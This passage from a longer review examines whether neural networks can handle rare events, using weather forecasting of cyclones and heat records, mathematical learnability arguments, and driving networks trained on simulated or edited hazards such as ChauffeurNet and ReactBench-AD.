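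Wessel and colleagues had found that the physics-based ensemble had the opposite fault and predicted too few records, but they used ECMWF's operational data as the truth instead of ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues show, with forecasts from 2020, that changing only the data used as the truth can reverse a ranking. The claim that networks generally fail on records no longer looks tenable for temperature, but the exact size of the networks' lead is uncertain.

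Neural networks still predict some aspects of cyclones poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 cyclones and found that the network FGN predicted location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they compared from 2025. However, FGN underestimated peak winds. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, so a network can learn about them from ordinary weather. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, though better than physics-based models on typhoon paths overall, was worse on rare sudden turns, like that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

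The good results on heat are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and networks usually scale their inputs by global averages, so a local record often lies well within the range of their training data. Forecasting it may need only translocation. In contrast, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the entire tropics. None of these comparisons repeats that test with an ensemble network, so it is unknown whether the newer designs would pass it.

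### Physics, hybrids and simulated storms

Giving rare events more weight during training cannot help with an event that has no examples. Many researchers therefore propose making networks obey the laws of physics. Sun and colleagues checked one such law, which says that in a mature cyclone the inward force from the pressure field roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

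Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's storms violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre. But the networks trained on the full data violated it about as badly, yet still forecast strong storms fairly well. So the missing examples were probably the main cause of the failure, and enforcing the balance might not fix the problem.

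A constraint has worked better against a different fault, a bias towards the climate of the training years. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that learned weather and climate models run too cold in today's climate because their training data centre on a period some 25 to 30 years earlier. Adding carbon dioxide as an input did not fully solve this. *WIND* (2026) reports that networks started in a warmer world drift back to the climate of their training years, and that holding the global average temperature at the warmer level stops the drift while still letting local weather develop freely. However, this method needs someone to supply the correct global average, much as Xu and colleagues supplied most of the law of gravity.

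Zhang and colleagues also suggest hybrids, in which networks replace only some components of a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues mention one, NeuralGCM, but caution against assuming it can handle gray swans before it has been tested. Ordinary training choices may also matter, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that errors on extreme temperatures varied more with the training strategy than with the type of network. For ECMWF's network, AIFS, the error barely grew with the severity of the Pacific Northwest heatwave, which would be surprising if networks had a limit that no training could remove.

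The most direct remedy is to create the missing storms with a physics-based model and add them to the training data. Waiting for the model to produce a strong storm by chance would take too long, so researchers start several simulations, stop the unpromising ones, and continue with slightly altered copies of the rest. Suppose an extreme storm requires three developments in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. Ordinary simulation would take about a thousand full runs to produce one, while running ten copies at each stage would take only about 30 partial runs.

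A fast network can help choose which simulations to continue, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025). According to GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026), the Chicago team claims that as few as five modelled extremes can substantially improve a network's forecasts of gray swans, but the release gives no figures for the improvement.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use gradient descent to make small changes to the starting weather instead of a network's weights. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They propose using such storms as training data, among other uses.

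### From the atmosphere to the road

Some of this probably applies to driving. A car's network may handle a familiar hazard in an unfamiliar city, as FourCastNet handled strong storms in a new ocean. It may also fail if the hazard only looks familiar. A slack cable on the road and a taut leash call for different actions but can look alike in a camera image, just as two storms can have the same pressure. A good average score is also weak evidence that the network can handle rare hazards, as it was for cyclones.

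The gray swans in the cyclone experiment were also simple in that they differed from known storms mainly in strength, so researchers knew what to delete and what to simulate. Koopman's dog was not an extreme case of anything, and before Koopman met it, an engineer would have had no particular reason to put it on a list.

The remedies depend even more on what is special about weather. Engineers know the physics of tyres and brakes well enough to simulate a car on ice, even if no car in the fleet has driven on it. They have no comparable equations for what a dog's owner will do when a car heads for the leash, or for how the driver behind will react if the car stops. A simulator's designers have to guess that behaviour or take it from recorded traffic, which may contain no such scene.

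## Arguments that the limit is mathematical

The fourth step of the critics' argument is that no amount of data, increase in size or change of design will fix the fault. Experiments can't establish this, because even if one network fails on cyclones withheld from its training data, a later design might succeed. The critics therefore need something closer to a proof. Several researchers have offered one, but most of their arguments apply to any learner or any computer program, and some would apply to people too.

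### No free lunch

The best-known results are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. Suppose a situation has four yes-or-no features, which makes 16 possible situations, and the right answer to each is either "stop" or "go". A learner sees the answers to 12 of them and has to guess the other four. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of those four answers. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, each guess is right in eight of them, so any set of guesses gets an average of two out of four right, the same as tossing a coin.

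The result is the same for a huge neural network, a hand-written rule, a person, and a program that picks the least plausible answer, so it is not a reason to replace neural networks with something else.

It also assumes that every way of completing the data is equally likely. If that were true, what happened on one road would carry no information about the next, and nobody could learn to drive. Real roads have regularities, and a learner does well if its built-in preferences match them. The preferences of Marcus's networks were a poor match for copying odd numbers. The theorem shows that every learner needs such preferences, but it can't show that networks have the wrong ones for driving.

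### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

A car that can't handle a new situation could still stop safely if it knew that the situation was new. Theorists have asked when a program can learn to tell. It trains only on ordinary inputs, and in use a share α of its inputs come from some other source that it has never seen. Its risk is:

risk = (1 − α) · P(rejects an ordinary input) + α · P(accepts an unfamiliar input)

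Out-of-distribution detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, gets close to the lowest possible risk in every case under consideration. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that it is not learnable if those cases include every possible pair of sources, one producing ordinary inputs and the other unfamiliar ones. One reason is that the two sources can overlap. If a patch of oil looks exactly like a damp road, no camera-based detector can tell them apart.

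Fang and colleagues found that even when overlap is ruled out, detectors built from standard, fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images made of three million numbers, each with 256 possible values, is more than seven million digits long. Without some assumption about how images relate to one another, a detector has no basis for accepting an ordinary image it hasn't already seen. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", where OOD stands for out-of-distribution.

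Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish tasks where a fixed amount of data is enough for every case from tasks where the algorithm always succeeds eventually, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

| Assumption about ordinary and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a fixed amount of data? |
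|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than some distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the frequencies of one kind vary smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the ordinary region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more variables | No |
| As in the previous row, and the ordinary inputs are spread out continuously | Yes | No |

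If a gap of τ separates ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones, any input within τ of a training example must be ordinary. A detector that accepts only those inputs never accepts an unfamiliar one, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as training examples fill in the ordinary region. Without a gap, unfamiliar inputs could lie between any two training examples, however close together.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. Roughly, if arbitrarily large sets of inputs could divide into ordinary and unfamiliar in every possible way, no fixed amount of data is enough for detection to work in every case. They suggest that practical detectors work reasonably well because real cases are less varied than this.

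Koopman's leash example shows how much the argument depends on assuming a gap. A photograph of a dog straining against an invisible cable differs in very few pixels from one of a dog jumping up to play, so the gap in pixels may be tiny. The gap could be large in the inner layers of a network whose features respond to tension and posture. Garov and Chaudhuri mention that a suitably trained network can create this kind of separation, but whether it does so for an unforeseen event is an empirical question. Filling in the region also takes a lot of data when there are many variables, for the same reason as in Bellman's curse of dimensionality.

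### Good networks that no algorithm can compute

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen showed in 2022 that, for some problems, an accurate and stable network exists but no algorithm can produce it, even with more data or computing power. Stable means that tiny changes to the network's input don't greatly change its output. They summarise the result in *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* and compare it to Alan Turing's proof that some computational problems can't be solved by any algorithm.

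In a University of Cambridge announcement, Antun attributes the limit to imperfect information. However accurate the data are, he says, "you can never get the perfect information to build the required neural network."

A small calculation shows how an imperfection of any size can matter. Suppose a program must find two weights, neither of them negative, that have the smallest possible sum and satisfy:

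w₁ + a·w₂ = 1

If a is slightly more than 1, the best choice is w₁ = 0 and w₂ just under 1. If a is slightly less than 1, the best choice is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The program can measure a to any precision, but never perfectly. If a is exactly 1, every measurement is consistent with both choices. The program must eventually stop measuring and output an answer, and some value of a will always fit its measurements but make that answer badly wrong.

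Both choices fit the equation, so the error on the training data hardly distinguishes them. But given the input (1, 0), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related result for a small network, that no algorithm can always find the weights with the lowest error. However, an algorithm that misses those weights may still find others that compute nearly the same function.

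Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's theorem applies only to some problems, and whether a problem is solvable also depends on how much accuracy the user wants. They give conditions under which algorithms can compute good networks, and built provably stable and accurate ones for medical scans. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), which is about producing images from such scans, cites their network FIRENET as an example. FIRENET relies on the image being sparse, meaning that a few numbers can describe most of it.

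Nobody has shown that driving is one of the unsolvable problems. The theorem also concerns tiny changes to an input, whereas a taut leash is a new event. It does count against networks on problems where something else does better. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen point out that trained networks can be unstable even where older methods are known to be stable, but no older method drives a car stably.

### Checking a network that seems to work

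*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training networks of a fixed design gives results that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good network can have the same design and almost the same weights as a bad one, which may make it hard to tell them apart by checking them after training.

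They consider data in two well-separated classes, where each example is a list of n numbers. For some distributions of such data, there is a network that classifies every training and test example correctly but is unstable on nearly half of them. Given M examples and any q between 0 and ½, at least (½ − q)M examples are unstable with a probability of at least:

1 − e^(−2q²M)

With 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, the probability that at least 4,800 examples are unstable is 99.97 percent. If n is large, a tiny random change to one of these unstable examples will almost always flip the network's answer, because the network's boundary between the classes runs exactly through them. Moving the boundary slightly gives a stable network that is also correct on all the data, so a training method that uses only the error can't distinguish the two networks.

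The theorem proves that such bad networks exist, but not that gradient descent usually finds them. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that training on slightly altered copies of each example could help, though checking every possible alteration is impractical when n is large.

They also prove that a network can pass all its tests and still be unstable on a later input, with a probability of k/2ⁿ⁺¹, where k depends on the data. If k = 1 and n = 20, that is about one in two million, and 10,000 tests would miss the problem more than 99 percent of the time. They conclude that the number of test examples needed to minimise the risk grows exponentially with n.

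This result is less serious for driving than it sounds. Testing misses these failures because they are so rare. With k = 1 and n = 100, their probability is about one in 2.5 × 10³⁰, so a car would almost certainly never meet one by chance, although an attacker might find one. If k is large enough for the failures to be common, ordinary testing will find them. Although the result rules out a guarantee that the network is stable everywhere, it still allows for evidence that failures are rare enough to tolerate, which is what He and colleagues want developers to aim for.

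### Systems that keep changing

The broadest claim comes from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in which Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that no machine will ever match general human intelligence. They say engineers would have to emulate the human brain in software, which would take a mathematical model that can predict the brain's behaviour. They argue that nobody can build such a model because the brain is a complex system, and that this holds for any AI software anyone might invent. If they are right, the hybrids of networks and explicit symbols that Marcus and Dickson recommend won't help either.

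Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, with seven features that Simon (2023) goes through in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. A complex system gains and loses elements, and even kinds of elements. Its elements interact in different ways depending on what they are, and several physical forces act on them at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings shifts. It is chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, the feature that matters most to Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine learning.

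In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at one time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has about 52 cents.

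Machine learning uses the average error on past data to estimate future error. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a system in use will always encounter some situations that its training distribution did not include. If so, a low training error does not guarantee a low error in use. They use the same point against the universal approximation theorem, which assumes a fixed function to approximate.

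The gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone can model it perfectly with a calculator. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, so their case also depends on the claim that the world changes without any learnable pattern. A model can also succeed without a guarantee. GraphCast had none for the Dubai storm, which was far outside the local record, but it predicted the rainfall well.

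Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger claim about novel situations. They write that the human brain can produce "responses adequate to the situation without any preparation", while machines will fail when they meet "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.) Taken literally, the claim about machines is false. Marcus's networks were tiny, yet they copied some even numbers they had never seen. Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite a programming test, SWE-bench Pro, that uses private code to keep the answers out of the training data. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on an older public test. Landgrebe and Smith note that the new test is also harder, so the gap doesn't show the effect of novelty alone. But models that couldn't cope with anything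 new would have scored close to zero.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim and compare it to the halting problem, Turing's example of a question that no program can answer in every case. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. He finds evidence for the first claim and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be found.

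Landgrebe and Smith reply that the restriction comes from physics and probably from the biology of human mathematical ability, which can describe only regularities. That is a claim about what people will be able to discover, and it is much harder to prove than a theorem about programs. In their 2026 paper, they say they don't consider the behaviour of a complex system uncomputable once somebody has the right model, but they think nobody can obtain that model. They call this "in-practice unobtainability". Rapaport had described their position in much the same way.

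### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman also argue that general intelligence is beyond any algorithm, but they start from the uses of objects. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stab somebody. Its possible uses depend on what else is around and what its user wants, so no one can list them all in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that an algorithm works within a set of possibilities fixed by its design, whereas an organism can notice a new use and act on it.

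Such cases are common in driving. A leash is for controlling a dog, but it becomes a barrier when it stretches across a road. A stop sign in a construction worker's hand is another example.

However, a program can handle things that nobody has listed. A pocket calculator applies a rule instead of looking up answers, so it can add pairs of numbers that no one has added before. A car also needs far less than a full account of what objects can do, because an endless variety of barriers calls for the same few responses: steering, speeding up or braking. The leash is a problem for a network that has no feature for "something is blocking the gap", but a network may still be able to learn that feature even though nobody can list every possible barrier.

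The argument is stronger where the right response is also new. When construction closed the only legal exit from Brooks's street, he had to work out that driving the wrong way down another street was acceptable. This example shows the limits of a fixed set of driving rules, but showing that no program could reach the same conclusion would take a further argument.

### Coping without an exact model

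Both of these arguments assume that a machine needs an adequate description of the world to act well in it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith apply this to driverless cars. According to Rapaport, they write that such cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", and that this is unattainable for complex systems. Rapaport objects that human drivers don't have that reliability either. He would compare the total number of serious accidents that human drivers and driverless cars have, even if some of the cars' accidents were of new kinds.

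Simon argues that a machine without an exact model of a hurricane or a stock market is no worse off than a person. People don't have exact models of these things either, and they often get by with rough ones. If that counts as coping, a machine with a rough model can cope too. If it doesn't, people can't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith have since accepted that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but they deny that it is theirs. They would drop the idea that the brain copes by computing a model.

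Landgrebe and Smith also deny Rapaport's charge that they demand perfection. They give the example of a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, which they say nobody can model at any level of exactness. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also reads them as requiring only predictions accurate enough to be reliable in context. But this standard makes their claim harder to defend, because they now have to show that no model will ever be good enough for any given task, including driving. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the best that machines can do to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. People still plan flights and evacuations around such forecasts.

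Another passage Rapaport quotes from the book claims that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". That is a serious problem for long forecasts, but drivers rarely need those. Suppose a car's prediction of where a cyclist will be is off by 10 centimetres, and the error doubles every second. The error is 80 centimetres after three seconds and about 100 metres after ten, when the prediction is useless. A car that can stop within three seconds and leaves a metre of space is safe, provided it updates its prediction from new observations several times a second.

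Frequent corrections don't help if the model leaves out a variable that matters. A car that predicted the positions of a dog and its owner to the millimetre would still hit the leash between them if its model didn't include the leash. The critics' underlying concern is this kind of omission, which can happen in a perfectly predictable world as well as a chaotic one.

Koopman coped without a model of the dog, the owner or the cable, because he slowed down before he knew what was wrong. A program could do the same, but something in the scene would have to make it slow down. Garov and Chaudhuri's results imply that it can't learn to recognise every strange scene without assuming something about how strange scenes differ from ordinary ones.

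## Training on simulated and edited rare events

Developers can give a network examples of events missing from its training data, and none of the mathematical results rules this out. Templeton's defence of driverless cars relies on simulators to supply these examples. Researchers have tested versions of this approach on driving networks since at least 2018.

### Learning from invented mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo to imitate expert drivers. The network received a view of the road from above, in which a separate system had drawn other road users as boxes, and output the car's path for the next two seconds. It trained on about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving, but imitation alone was not enough. For instance, on a narrow street with a parked car, the network would get stuck behind the parked car or hit it.

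One cause was that small errors accumulate. Experts stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back there. When a network drifts slightly, it reaches a position that its training data barely cover, and its next output is likely to be worse. The network could also learn a shortcut from the car's recent motion, which was part of its input. Experts slow down before they reach a stop sign, so a network could learn to stop only when the car was already slowing, and then never begin to slow when it was driving by itself. To prevent this, the researchers hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

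They then invented bad situations. They took a recorded path, shifted the car by up to half a metre at the midpoint, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. Some of the new paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, which never happened in the recordings. They also added penalties to the training error, including one for collisions:

collision penalty = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

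The sum covers every point in an image of width W and height H. B is the network's estimate of the probability that its car occupies that point, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. A network that accurately imitates safe driving has a penalty near zero on every recorded example, so it learns almost nothing from the penalty. The invented collisions made the penalty useful throughout training.

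The final version also ignored the imitation error on a random half of the examples. It collided in about 10 percent of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, while the versions that lacked some of these changes collided in about half. A few approaches were so fast that they left little time to steer round the parked car. In another 20 tests, where the simulated car started off-centre before a bend, the pure imitator never recovered and the final version always did. Yet the pure imitator matched the experts' recorded paths more closely than the final version, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse model.

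The final network drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues report that it was sometimes too aggressive in novel and rare situations, such as when trying to pass a slow vehicle. Moving a car half a metre in the training data teaches a network to recover from its own small errors, but it adds no new kinds of event. The researchers expected that thoroughly exploring rare situations in simulation would be the key to further progress.

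### Keeping only the dangerous moments

In a simulator that reproduces traffic accurately, dangerous events are as rare as they are on real roads. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun, Henry Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way around this. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. Here the network controlled the traffic around the car under test, and in the simplest version it earned 20 points whenever that car crashed. Most moments in traffic have no bearing on whether a crash follows, so, as Liu and Feng's variance theorem predicts, they add noise that obscures the useful signal.

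The dense version estimates at each moment whether a crash could follow within about a second. It deletes the moments when the risk is negligible and treats the rest as consecutive. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the test car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle used the opening to change lanes and cause a collision. Training passes the reward for the crash straight back to the cut-in, skipping the 28 uneventful steps in between. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives another driver running a red light as an example of what the method keeps. On a simulated three-lane highway, the method discarded 99.3 percent of all time steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes a later version that also starts each run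 in a critical situation.

The main use of the method is to measure how often a car would crash in normal traffic. The trained traffic is much more hostile than real traffic, so each crash gets a weight:

weight = probability of these events in real traffic / probability of these events in the test

If a car cuts in front of another in a certain way 1 time in 10,000 on real roads and 1 time in 10 in the test, a crash this causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. In one experiment, a simulated car crashed about once in 310 hostile tests and once in 6.3 million natural ones, and the weighted results agreed with the natural rate. Estimating that rate to within about 30 percent took 190 million natural tests but only about 91,000 hostile ones, 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track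 and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million natural tests for each, a reduction of more than 100,000 times.

These figures apply only to testing a car. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses could also speed up training, but they leave that to later work. Their simulator varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles.

### Scenes that no car has recorded

Conventional simulators draw their streets with computer graphics. *SafeGen* (2026) lists drawbacks including artificial textures, simplified sensor faults and a restricted set of manoeuvres, so success in the simulator may not carry over to real streets. A generative world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what a car's sensors would pick up next, given what the car does. It can therefore continue a recorded scene as if the driver had turned left instead of right. *HelloWorld*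 (2026) points out that the recording itself cannot show this.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and laser distance measurements (lidar). Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words for the model to generate. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

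This is broad pretraining again, as general video supplies the variation that driving logs lack. But Waymo gives no figures for how realistic the scenes are or how much training on them improves its cars' safety. It says that long simulations are harder to keep stable, and that a more efficient version of the model helps. Realistic images also don't guarantee realistic behaviour, since a simulated elephant could look real but react to a car in a way that no elephant would.

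A more worrying fault comes from the driving logs, in which almost every dangerous situation ended well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so a world model trained on the logs may be unable to produce a collision. If a car uses such a model to compare two plans, driving at a pedestrian can look as safe as stopping. The paper proposes training on videos of real accidents as well as routine driving, and tests the resulting model's choice of actions on sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings.

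Other teams also mix different kinds of data. *ReSim* (2025) does so because collecting enough hazardous driving data on real roads isn't feasible. *HelloWorld* describes a trade-off between driving data, which have detailed labels but too little variety, and general video, which has variety but lacks the geometric information a simulator needs.

Developers can steer a generator towards dangerous scenes, but it may then keep producing the same few kinds. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns of this and says the field has no standard way to measure how much of the range of rare events the generated scenes cover, whether their causes and effects are plausible, or whether they make a car safer. A large set of generated hazards could therefore be less useful than a much smaller, well-chosen set, and developers would currently find it hard to tell.

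### Adding one hazard to a real scene

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoided many of these problems by adding a single object to each real recorded scene, either a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. A graphics program drew the object at the right size and position in every camera view and earlier frame that a network would receive, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Any difference between a network's plans for the original and edited scenes must therefore come from the object.

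The researchers edited 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public collection of driving recordings, and 1,045 from an Nvidia collection. The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. Each object blocked the path the car had actually driven, at the point its front bumper would reach after a time τ of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds.

The main score, P, is the percentage of plans that neither cause a collision nor leave the drivable area. (The Nvidia scenes have no maps, so P covers only collisions there.) A plan can be safe by luck, for example because the car was about to slow down anyway. The researchers therefore also took the plan that the network had made for the original scene and checked whether it would have hit the added object:

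ΔP = P with the object visible − P with the object hidden

A ΔP of zero means that seeing the object made the plans no safer overall. When both plans end in a collision, a second measure compares the car's speed at contact.

The tests covered six driving models. Four were built on networks that handle images and language, and two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, on video generators. The table gives ΔP in percentage points for NAVSIM scenes with the object two seconds ahead.

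| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |

Nvidia's two Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM, because its cameras differ from the ones they are designed for and its frames are further apart. They mostly did better on Nvidia's own scenes, but even in the best result there, from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62 percent of plans were unsafe. AutoVLA often hardly reacted. In 35 percent of scenes with a crossing pedestrian, its two plans differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

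Most of these collisions were easy to avoid. A car at speed v that is τ seconds from an obstacle has a distance of vτ in which to stop, and braking at a rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, so it needs:

a = v / 2τ

A car travelling at 20 km/h, two seconds from a collision, can stop in time by braking at 1.4 m/s², whereas hard braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s². Some collisions were unavoidable only when the car had half a second, and leaving those out barely changed the results. An ordinary object detector found 99.3 percent of the objects, so they were not hard to recognise. The Alpamayo models usually generated text saying that the car should slow or stop for the pedestrian, but the paths they planned did not include hard enough braking.

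Further training on ordinary driving seems to have weakened the reactions. At speeds below 20 km/h, ReCogDrive's ΔP for stationary cars fell from 10.4 after its first stage of training to 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. Its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8 over the same stages. The first drop may have another cause, because the part of the network that outputs the path also changed between the first and second stages.

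### Teaching a network to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to fix ReCogDrive. They first checked whether reinforcement learning could work by having the network generate 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes. Training would have strengthened a safe plan in only 1.3 percent of the scenes, because reinforcement learning can reward only plans that the network already generates, and ReCogDrive almost never generated a plan to stop.

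So they wrote the right answers themselves. The car keeps to its recorded path but brakes at a constant rate, aiming to stop one metre before the object:

a = min(v₀² / 2Δs, 8 m/s²)

s(t) = v₀t − ½at²

Here v₀ is the starting speed, Δs is the distance to the stopping point and s(t) is how far the car has travelled after t seconds. A car travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) with an obstacle 15 metres ahead has 14 metres to stop in, so it brakes at about 3.6 m/s² and stops after 2.8 seconds.

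The new training data contained 11,742 such scenes. A network trained only on these could learn to brake whenever part of an image looked pasted in, so the researchers made as many scenes with the same objects safely beside the path, where the network should drive on. They mixed in an equal number of unedited scenes and trained for only 276 steps. They adjusted only the part of the network that outputs the path, not the part that interprets the image.

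They also built two tests of whether the training helped in new situations. In the first, they placed a camel, horse, cow, roe deer or sheep in the car's path in 291 scenes, although the new training data contained no animals. The second used 308 real recordings with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. The researchers kept the image and changed only the speed and past motion that the network received, so that the car appeared to be about to hit the vehicle. These recordings have no version without the vehicle, so the result is P itself.

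| Test, averaged over the four values of τ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Added pedestrians and cars (ΔP) | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Added animals (ΔP) | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Real stationary vehicles (P) | 6.8% | 54.2% |

Contact speeds also fell, with the average on the real vehicles dropping from 21.4 to 14.3 km/h. The score on ordinary driving fell only slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0. The network rarely braked without reason. In the unedited versions of the test scenes, it planned to cover at least 20 percent less distance than before in only 0.9 percent of cases.

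The animal result is the most interesting one for the critics' argument. Training did not change the part of the network that interprets images, so that part must already have produced some signal common to camels and pedestrians. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that this signal encodes whether the path is blocked. In the earlier two-variable model of a car, it would be a feature b that equals 1 when anything is in the way. Expert drivers rarely get close to an obstacle at speed, so ordinary data barely determine the weight on b. Examples with edited pedestrians and cars do determine it, and the network then responds the same way to anything else that sets b to 1.

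The test was fairly easy, though. The animals were missing only from the last stage of training, since the broad range of images used in pretraining almost certainly included camels. They also stood exactly where the pedestrians had stood, in plain view. The benchmark scores a single plan instead of letting the car drive on and replan, so it can't show whether a late reaction would have been enough. Nearly half of the plans for real vehicles were still unsafe.

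### Endless situations, few responses

Theodoridis and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that the open-ended situations in the long tail require a much smaller set of behaviours, such as emergency braking. Developers could teach the network those behaviours directly and rely on it to apply them in situations it has never encountered.

If this is right, a heavy tail matters much less, because a network trained to brake for one type of hazard could also brake for every other type that it recognises as blocking the road.

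Koopman's own encounter fits half of the idea. He only had to slow down and stop, which is an ordinary response, but it was hard to know that he should because the gap between the dog and its owner looked empty. The animal test doesn't show whether a network could recognize the need to stop in such a case, since a camel in the road visibly blocks the car's path.

In other cases, braking is the wrong response. Waymo's published simulations include driving out of a fire, where stopping could be the worst choice, and evading a vehicle coming the wrong way, where stopping may leave the car in its path. In one crash that Feng and colleagues' hostile traffic produced, the test car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another vehicle beside it. On Brooks's closed-off street, a car that had learned only to stop would have stayed there until the construction was finished.

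These responses form a small set only when described broadly as steering, accelerating and braking. Feng and colleagues' simulated vehicles choose from 33 actions every tenth of a second, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different sequences in three seconds. A network can learn to brake hard in its lane from a few thousand examples because the sequence is nearly the same in every scene. Escaping a fire requires a different sequence each time, depending on the road, the smoke and the other cars.

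The idea therefore works best for hazards where stopping is safe. These may well be the majority in city traffic, but *ReactBench-AD* can't show how common they are because it only includes situations with an obstacle close ahead.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

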